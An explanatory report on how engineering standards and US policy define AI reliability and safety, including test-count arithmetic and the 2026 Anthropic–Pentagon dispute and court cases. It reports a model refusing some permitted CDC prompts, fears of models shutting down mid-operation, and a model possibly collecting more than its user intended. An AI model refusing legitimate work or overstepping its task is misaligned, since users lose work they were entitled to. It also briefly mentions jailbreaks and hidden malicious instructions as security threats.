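# Reliability and safety in high-stakes AI: how government agencies and AI developers define them, and how the two could be reconciled

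## What reliability, safety and assurance mean

Engineers require reliability and safety of machines whose failure could kill people or destroy something valuable. Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Both ideas are much older than computers. Builders of boilers, railways and aircraft needed them, and the designers of the digital systems that now control aircraft and railway signals inherited them.

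Government agencies that buy AI for weapons and public services, or license it for aircraft and cars, mostly want to know whether a system does its job under stated conditions. Companies that build general-purpose AI models mostly test whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Each group can therefore have good evidence on its own question and almost none on the other's.

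### Definitions from three standards

The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since late 2025, has long had a standard for preventing accidental harm from its equipment. The standard is *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, and its current edition is the Air Force's amended version, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The 2012 text defines safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to such harm, and it can exist even when every part is working properly. The standard calls an accident a "mishap", and apart from environmental damage, the term covers only unintended harm. A missile exploding in its rack is therefore a mishap, but a missile killing the people its crew aimed at is not.

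Taken literally, freedom from all such conditions would rule out every weapon and most vehicles. In practice, engineers who apply MIL-STD-882E assess risk, which combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. A mishap is "catastrophic" if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. Probability ranges from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic but improbable mishap still rates as a medium risk. A hazard counts as eliminated only if the design removes it entirely, regardless of any training or warning labels. An official with the right authority decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and must accept it before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

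Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, cites a similar but shorter definition from an international guide, which describes safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Chinese has one word for both safety and security, and Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all safety is the same"), argues for separating the two concepts. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm an attacker or abuser may do to the system and what it protects. A security problem can become a safety problem, as when an attacker disables a train's brakes. AI companies often include deliberate misuse under "safety", which a military safety engineer would not expect.

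In the United States, the usual starting point for AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven properties of a trustworthy system. The first is "valid and reliable", and the second is "safe". The other five cover security and resilience, accountability and transparency, how well people can explain and interpret what the system does, privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

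NIST lists reliability and safety separately and takes both definitions from an international standards vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), also known as TS 5723. A reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Under defined conditions, a safe system does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. This separation also leads to mismatches between standards. When NIST compared its list with ISO/IEC 5339, a document about AI applications, it found three clauses corresponding to "valid and reliable" and none to "safe".

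Both definitions depend on the word "conditions". Somebody has to state the tasks, users and circumstances the system is meant for, and testers have to cover them. Together these make up the system's domain of use, which is similar to what engineers of driverless cars call the operational design domain. Without a stated domain, a claim of reliability is meaningless because nobody can tell which failures count. The domain is fairly easy to write down for a braking system but not for a model that will answer any question from anyone, and a good deal of the disagreement between agencies and AI companies arises from this difficulty.

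The vocabulary defines robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST extends this to uses that the designers did not foresee, where the system should at least minimise potential harm. Availability means that an authorised user can access and use the system on demand. An aircraft that flies well is unavailable while it is grounded, and so is a model whose supplier has switched off access.

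NIST is revising the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House instructed the agency to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions do not change the definitions of reliability or safety.

### Why neither property implies the other

Consider a hospital pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein.

- It delivers the prescribed dose every time and refuses any dose above a safe limit. It is reliable and safe.
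- It delivers exactly the dose a nurse types in, including one with a misplaced decimal point, because the specification contained no upper limit. It is reliable and unsafe.
- It stops and sounds an alarm several times a day, and a nurse gives the drug by hand. It is unreliable and, if a short interruption does the patient no harm, safe.
- It runs fast at unpredictable moments. It is neither.

The pump that obeys the misplaced decimal point is the troublesome one, because more testing against the specification would only confirm that it works. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), Joshua Kroll and Valdis Berzins of the Naval Postgraduate School describe two checks that engineers make. Verification compares the real system's behaviour with the specification. Validation examines whether the specification captures what the people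 concerned wanted, and the pump fails this check even though it passes verification.

Real accidents follow the same pattern. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between parts that all meet their requirements, and they include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among their examples. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle to the airflow. On two flights the sensor was wrong, so a part did fail, but the software responded to the bad reading as its designers had specified. Zhao gives a clearer example, a car whose perception system has no hardware fault but is still dangerous because it cannot recognise enough of what is on the road.

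The opposite case, failing safely, is a deliberate design strategy. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a train that stops when something breaks, which delays passengers but doesn't hurt them. The strategy requires a safe state to fall back on, which an aircraft in mid-flight lacks, and it often requires a person to take over. Kroll and Berzins warn that people who supervise automatic systems are often bad at taking over because their attention flags, false alarms wear them down, and their skills decay without practice.

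Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, concluded in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", because safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components. In *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, a reliability engineer with more than thirty years in the field accepts that either property can occur without the other but maintains that the two still correlate in working plants. These positions are compatible. A plant that breaks down less often probably has fewer accidents, but a regulator still cannot infer the safety of a particular machine from its breakdown record.

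NIST's framework is also compatible with Leveson's view that a system can be safe without being reliable. NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base on which the other properties rest. But trustworthiness includes doing the job as well as being safe. The halted train is safe but not trustworthy, because it doesn't take passengers anywhere.

### What changes with software and learned models

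The classical methods of measuring reliability were developed for parts that wear out. In a batch of bearings, a few weak ones fail early, and the rest run for years before they wear out. Because the bearings fail at different times, a manufacturer can test a thousand, count the failures and predict how the next thousand will perform. For the same reason, a second bearing is a useful backup.

Software fails differently, because a programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and stays there until somebody corrects it. Engineers call such a fault systematic. Running the program for a month does not weed out weak copies, because all the copies are the same, and an identical backup will fail on the same input at the same moment. Failures look random because the inputs that trigger the fault arrive in an unpredictable order.

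A reliability figure for software describes how a program performs on a particular mix of inputs. Suppose a vision system misses one object in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. It misses about one in 5,000 overall if 1% of the objects appear at night, but about one in 200 if half of them do, even though the code is the same.

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each software function by how much control it has and how severe a mishap it could contribute to, and the grade determines how deeply they must analyse and test it. This analysis needs a statement of what the function should do, which may not exist for a model that has learned its behaviour from data. Kroll and Berzins point out that the developers of such a model never write down what it should do in each situation. They choose a data set and a training objective, and the specification is whatever follows from those. Kroll and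 Berzins ask what anyone is supposed to verify in that case. They add that a finite data set cannot cover every situation, so the model will perform worse in the field than in the laboratory. Its performance can fall further as conditions move away from those in the data, whether on their own or because of an adversary.

Confidence in a critical system has traditionally come from near-complete understanding of how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding out of reach for learned models at present, so they would trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that check its behaviour. They concede that a checking system may need a learned model too. In a driverless car, for example, it has to detect other cars, and it probably needs a learned model to do that.

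### Assurance, and how many trials it takes

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has the properties claimed for it. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work on making AI more reliable but argue that it does not amount to assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. Developers may set out the evidence and reasoning in a structured document, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. An agency may also set an acceptance criterion, a threshold the system must meet before the agency will use or license it. The agency sets this threshold before testing so that nobody can change it afterwards. Where the law or a contract requires certification, an authority or accredited body makes a formal finding that the system meets a standard or rule, so how informative a certificate is depends on that standard or rule.

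Many acceptance criteria take the form "at least this reliable, with at least this much confidence", and for a test without any failures the arithmetic is short. Let R be the required reliability, the probability that the system succeeds in a single trial. A system that only just reaches R will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability R × R × … × R, or Rⁿ. A worse system has a smaller chance. To be confident at level C that a clean record is not the luck of a substandard system, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 1 − C:

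Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

**n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up to a whole number.**

For 90% reliability at 80% confidence, ln(0.2) / ln(0.9) is 15.3, so the tester needs 16 trials. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.1, so the tester needs 299.

The 80% means that a system less than 90% reliable would fail the test at least four times in five, not that this system has an 80% chance of being at least 90% reliable. The test can also fail a reliable system. A system that is 99% reliable has about a 15% chance of at least one failure in 16 trials, and after a failure the formula no longer applies. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 29 trials to support the same claim.

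Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or five weeks at one trial per second. Bloomfield and Rushby say the traditional requirement for critical computer systems is less than one failure in a billion. Showing that would take 95 years at the same pace, so they hold that testing alone cannot assure such systems.

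Even the modest figures depend on three assumptions, and AI makes all three harder to meet. The trials must be independent, but 299 nearly identical pictures of one street are closer to one trial than to 299. The trials must also be drawn from real use, with each kind of input appearing as often as it will in practice. Otherwise the result applies to a different mix of inputs, as with the vision system tested by day. Finally, the system must stay unchanged, because if the supplier updates the model, the earlier trials tested a different system.

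The formula also gives the same result whatever the tester counts as a failure. If a failure is an uncompleted task, 299 clean trials are decent evidence that the system works in its domain of use, but if a failure is a death, they are nearly worthless, because the tolerable rate is far below one in a hundred. Misuse is even harder to test for, because somebody who wants a model's help with an attack searches for a request that succeeds, and a success rate over random inputs puts no limit on what such a search may find.

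## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, disagreed about whether a model was reliable enough to control a weapon, and about which of them should decide. By autumn the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's Claude models, and two federal courts had reached opposite results under different laws. Neither side had published a test of a model's reliability for this use.

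### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wanted three million civilian and military staff to have access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. New models were to be deployed within 30 days of public release, and he made meeting that schedule "a primary procurement criterion". A monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas in which to eliminate "blockers". He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

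Hegseth also gave officials 90 days to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity", because he objected to ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. They had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. The Pentagon was to use only models whose usage policies did not limit lawful military applications.

Hegseth asked for measures of speed, objectivity, usage and "mission impact", but the public text of the strategy contains no limit on how often a model may fail. The 30-day schedule would make such a limit harder to check, because testers would have to restart their trials with each new model.

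### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains much of the public record of what followed. The Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, under a usage policy that allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform Pentagon staff use to access AI models, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance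 of Americans.

Both restrictions were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. No one complained about Claude's performance in its existing work. Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback, and Hegseth spoke of the model's "exquisite capabilities".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two exceptions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He did not oppose them in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would endanger American troops and civilians. Testing could support or refute this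 claim, and a better model could make it obsolete. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He added that such weapons would also need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, so a better model alone would not have satisfied him.

Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance was about rights. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He considered this incompatible with democratic values and thought the law had not caught up. Testing the model cannot answer this objection, and a more reliable model would make the problem worse because it would assemble the picture more accurately. During the negotiations, Anthropic did raise one testable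 concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the objection about rights would still apply to a model that collected exactly what its user asked for.

### The Pentagon's reply and the ultimatum

The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier, must determine how the military uses its tools. Officials said they would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. Michael considered this an "approval role" in operations. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in weapons that work without human involvement. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon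 to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, it said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the excluded purposes.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems. The Pentagon had never applied that label to an American company. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

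At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed formal designations under two separate laws on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

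### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in San Francisco over the first designation and the orders by Trump and Hegseth, and one in Washington over the other designation. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on 26 March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she declined to decide who should judge what Claude can safely do, which she called a question of public policy. Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. She considered whether the government could lawfully go further and punish the company.

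On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing, and had applied a law on sabotage by an adversary beyond its scope. Much of the ruling concerns a four-page risk memo in which Michael warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and that Anthropic might disable it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, was that a deployed model stays the same and that the company has no access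 to alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, comparing its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". It conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other "black box" model.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The court decided the case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is broader than the law Lin applied. The majority read the act to cover the risk that any person, whatever their motive, may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not help its case, because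 the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber" and Anthropic shapes each new version in training.

Reuters, in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), quoted the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This is mainly a fear about availability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) reflects the same fear when it calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". Michael had said his own doubts began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

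The government had a better example of a restricted model failing to do its job. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An agency that needs an answer counts a refusal as a failure, while a developer may count the same refusal as a safeguard that worked.

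At the hearing in May, two judges also cited Claude's unreliability against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But unpredictability is a weak reason to exclude Anthropic in particular, because the models that would replace Claude are also unpredictable. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

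By then the Pentagon had largely carried out the removal. In early March its chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using them, including in the Maven Smart System, military software made by the data company Palantir. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court was likely to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

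### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the move against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports OpenAI's statement that its deal had more safeguards than any other for classified AI work, and that the contract would respect its guardrails against mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Yet the contract also allows use "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's blog, as quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to enforce its limits partly through technical systems it had not yet built. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

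A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their contract. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it bars intentional use of the system "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon understands this to include tracking people through commercially bought data. Buying such data is legal, and it was Amodei's main example of what the law fails to prevent. So the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a written limit close to one it had refused Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a principle that suppliers may not restrict lawful use. However, the wording covers only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, so it would not apply if a model collected more than its user intended.

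In September The Intercept (2026) published findings from more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents, which it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents concern the deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 and later amendments to them. The government heavily redacted many of the pages, which limits any comparison of terms. In a companion article, The Intercept (2026) reported that the documents include a Pentagon request to OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", which bears directly on reliability.

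Testers can measure how often a model refuses requests, which is a kind of failure rate. But a model that answers every request may still name the wrong target.

Google had signed a deal for classified work by the end of April. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon also announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts also applied to Google's deal. In February he had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

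### What evidence could have settled the question

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's position came from its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". He published no failure rate and did not say what rate would be good enough. The Pentagon, which was testing the models, published no figures either. Without a threshold, no one can show that "not reliable enough" is wrong, and Anthropic could keep giving that answer however much Claude improved.

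To make the claim testable, the two sides would have had to agree on a domain of use, a definition of failure and an acceptance criterion. Suppose they had chosen a drone that attacks armoured vehicles in open country, and had agreed that it may pick a wrong target at most once in 1,000 engagements. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995 trials without a failure. That many live trials would be expensive, and simulated trials are useful only to the extent that the simulation matches real conditions. If an enemy learned to disguise its vehicles, the drone would also face different inputs, which would weaken the result. Even so, a few hundred trials with several wrong targets would have been strong evidence for Anthropic's position, while thousands without one would have put the company under pressure to reconsider. The joint research that Anthropic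 offered could have produced such evidence.

Whether one wrong target in 1,000 is acceptable is a judgement about risk that trials cannot settle. The Pentagon's argument is strongest here, because people in a democracy expect accountable officials to make such judgements about war, and a company's executives answer only to its owners. Amodei hinted at a standard when he wrote that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on for the judgement that "highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". By that standard, a weapon would have to do at least as well as soldiers in the same situations, so testers would also need an error rate for the soldiers.

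The Pentagon's argument is also incomplete, because a system can fail even when its use is lawful and the right officer ordered it. For example, a commander can lawfully order an attack with a weapon that then mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires testing of autonomous weapons, but in the dispute officials relied on their authority to decide and offered no evidence of how well a frontier model would perform. A supplier that knows of a defect also has good reason to warn the buyer, and may decline to sell the system for that use.

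The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but this did not bring the sides closer. If that was true, the two exceptions would have barely restricted the military in 2026. But the Pentagon could change its plans more easily than a contract, so Anthropic had a reason to want the exceptions in writing and the Pentagon had a reason to keep them out.

### The Minab school strike

In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei discussed the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International describes it as an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have crossed Anthropic's lines.

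Anthropic's line on weapons rules out one type of use, in which no person takes part in selecting and engaging the target. If a model suggests a target and an officer approves it, the weapon is not fully autonomous, so the line permits the use even if the target turns out to be a school. Yet the reason Amodei gave for the line, that unreliable models put civilians at risk, also applies to targets that a model only suggests. The officer might catch a mistake, but Kroll and Berzins warn that people who supervise automatic systems are often bad at this.

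A limit based on type of use has a practical advantage, because both parties can write it into a contract and know before an operation whether a planned use is allowed. A limit based on outcomes, such as a maximum rate of wrong targets, would be closer to what a safety engineer measures. But Anthropic could not have applied such a limit without knowing what Claude contributed to each strike, and it did not know that even for Minab.

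## How US policy documents define reliable AI

The main US policy documents on the government's own AI define reliability but set no maximum failure rate. The definition for military AI has changed. Under the Pentagon's 2020 principles, a system had to be safe to count as reliable, whereas the presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires four properties that include reliability but not safety.

### The Pentagon's 2020 principle

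In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its *AI Principles* states that a reliable system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and that the Pentagon should test the system's safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as it is in service.

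The Department of Defense adopted the five principles in February 2020 but changed the wording. It replaced "domain of use" with "explicit, well-defined uses" and "robustness" with "effectiveness", and both changes weaken the requirement. A use can be just a task, such as finding ships in satellite images, while a domain of use also covers the users and the conditions. A ship detector may be effective in the tropics but not robust enough to work among Arctic ice, and a test of effectiveness would not necessarily reveal this unless the defined use includes the Arctic. The advisers' "governable" principle called for systems that could avoid "unintended harm or disruption", which the department changed to "unintended consequences".

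The Pentagon's principle is broader than the engineering definition of reliability. An engineer would call a hospital pump reliable if it delivered a fatal dose exactly as the nurse typed it, but the pump would fail the principle because it is unsafe. The principle also depends on someone being able to list the system's uses, which is hard for a chatbot available to three million staff.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the principles through later policy. The Pentagon based its Responsible AI programme on them and in 2022 set out 64 lines of work for implementing the programme. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy shifted the term's emphasis to using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The office in charge of the programme had filled only three of its ten posts by February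 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

### Four properties in NSPM-11

President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that NSPM-11 keeps the earlier language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

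The White House memorandum requires all AI that these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The last column of the table below suggests what a tester could measure for each property.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Failures per trial or per hour in the stated conditions |
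| Robustness | The ability to "maintain a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | How far performance falls as conditions change |
| Steerability | The ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives | How often the system follows the objectives it is given |
| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed" | Whether operators notice a bad outcome and stop it in time |

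The definition of reliability is almost the same as NIST's, but it omits the phrase about a given time. The omission matters for systems that run continuously. If a system fails at a steady average rate of once in 1,000 hours, it has a 99.9% chance of running for one hour without a failure, but only about a 49% chance of running for 30 days without one. An official who reports the system's reliability without stating a time period could honestly give either figure.

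The definition of robustness has changed too. In NIST's version, a robust system maintains "its" level of performance, while in the memorandum it maintains "a" level, which could be low. The memorandum also leaves out NIST's aim of minimising harm in unexpected circumstances.

Whether a model is steerable depends on whose objectives it is supposed to follow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes steerability to mean that a model can be steered to follow the commander's intent. But a company that trains a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon is also shaping its internal behaviour towards an objective. Anthropic and the Pentagon could therefore both have wanted a steerable model and still disagreed about who should set its objectives.

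The memorandum does not use the word "safety", and a model can have all four properties without being safe. For example, a model that plans routes for army convoys might find the fastest route every time, cope with bad weather, accept new objectives and let its operators stop it. It could still send a tank over a bridge that will collapse if it has no data on how much weight each bridge can bear. Controllability helps only if an operator notices the problem before the tank reaches the bridge.

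The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" has the same gap. It covers degraded performance and the loss or leakage of data, including through malfunctions and attacks. The collapsed bridge would be a mishap under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, but it might not be an incident under the memorandum, because the planner performed as designed and lost no data.

The military must still address safety, because the memorandum requires AI to comply with applicable laws and policies and does not repeal MIL-STD-882E. But an official who works only from the memorandum's list of required properties has no reason to ask for a hazard analysis.

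### The clause against supplier control

The same section of the memorandum addresses a concern shared by Anthropic's critics in the Pentagon. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary has the capability to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no one can materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the clause concerns capability, a supplier's promise never to use a shut-off switch would not be enough.

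Each of these verbs also describes something a developer might do for safety:

- **Prevent use.** The developer trains the model to refuse requests for malware, and an officer planning an authorised cyber operation gets no answer.
- **Disable.** The developer suspends an account that appears to be misusing the model. If the suspicion is wrong, a unit loses a tool in the middle of a mission.
- **Degrade.** The developer passes risky requests to a weaker model, and the user gets a worse answer, perhaps without knowing why.
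- **Modify.** The developer changes the model after somebody finds a way around its refusals, and the Pentagon's test results now describe a model it no longer has.

The military user sees both the suspended account and the refusal as losses of availability, while the developer would see them as safeguards that worked, as with Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The buyer has good reasons for the clause. A commander cannot plan reliably if someone outside the chain of command controls a switch, even someone with good intentions. A hacker who breaks into the company could also use the company's switch, which may be why the clause names adversaries alongside companies. Control over modifications also keeps the buyer's test results valid.

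Developers also have good reasons for safeguards. They sell a general model to customers whose requests they cannot foresee. A thief with stolen credentials, a disloyal employee or an instruction hidden in a document can cause harm through an authorised account, and the model's refusal may then be the last barrier. A developer may also discover a dangerous flaw after delivery and want to withdraw the model, as a carmaker recalls a car with bad brakes.

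The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile on shut-off switches. Controllability already requires that somebody can take corrective action, so the government can hold the switch and the developer can warn it when the switch is needed. Refusals are harder because they are part of the model. A trained refusal does not let the company intervene during a mission, and a buyer can discover it beforehand by testing, so it breaches the clause only if the clause is read broadly enough to cover preventing a use in advance. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum does not settle whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set such limits.

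A supplier could lose its contracts if officials choose the broad reading. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with a company that has repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists the dispute with Anthropic among the events that led the administration to this position.

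### What Congress required for 2026

Congress took a different approach in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), as copied in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a team drawn from across the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validation. The depth of each assessment is to depend on the risk of the model's final use.

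The framework must also include compliance with "ethical principles", which the section does not name. The Congressional Research Service (2026) interprets these as the Pentagon's own principles. If that is correct, the 2020 principle still applies, and the assessors must consider safety even though the memorandum does not mention it.

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) consider it understandable that Congress set no thresholds, since a number written into law may soon be out of date. They are more worried that the section requires assessments only of "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. A powerful model used by a few dozen targeting specialists could therefore go unassessed, even though its errors might do far more damage than those of a popular writing assistant.

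Two other sections deal with security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on threats specific to AI, including tampering, hidden malicious instructions and "model jailbreaks", tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks are a threat only if some of those safeguards are worth keeping, so Congress agrees with the developers, at least in part. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers contractors. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework to protect AI systems from theft and tampering, with the strictest protection for the most capable ones, and to weigh the benefits of this protection against how much it would slow AI development.

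The act and the January strategy also set different timelines. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of release, but Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software on their networks. Each service also decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence before adapting the model for ships' turbines. A common framework could fix this, but the team has until 1 June 2027 to finish it, nearly 17 months after Hegseth announced the 30-day target.

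### Deadlines, and the plans for 2027

The public can see little of what the Pentagon has delivered.

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the assessment team (section 1533) | 1 June 2026 |
| Department-wide AI security policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 |
| Progress report on security rules for contractors (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 |
| Report on AI security practices (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 |
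| Governance policy for AI in national security systems (NSPM-11) | 3 September 2026 |
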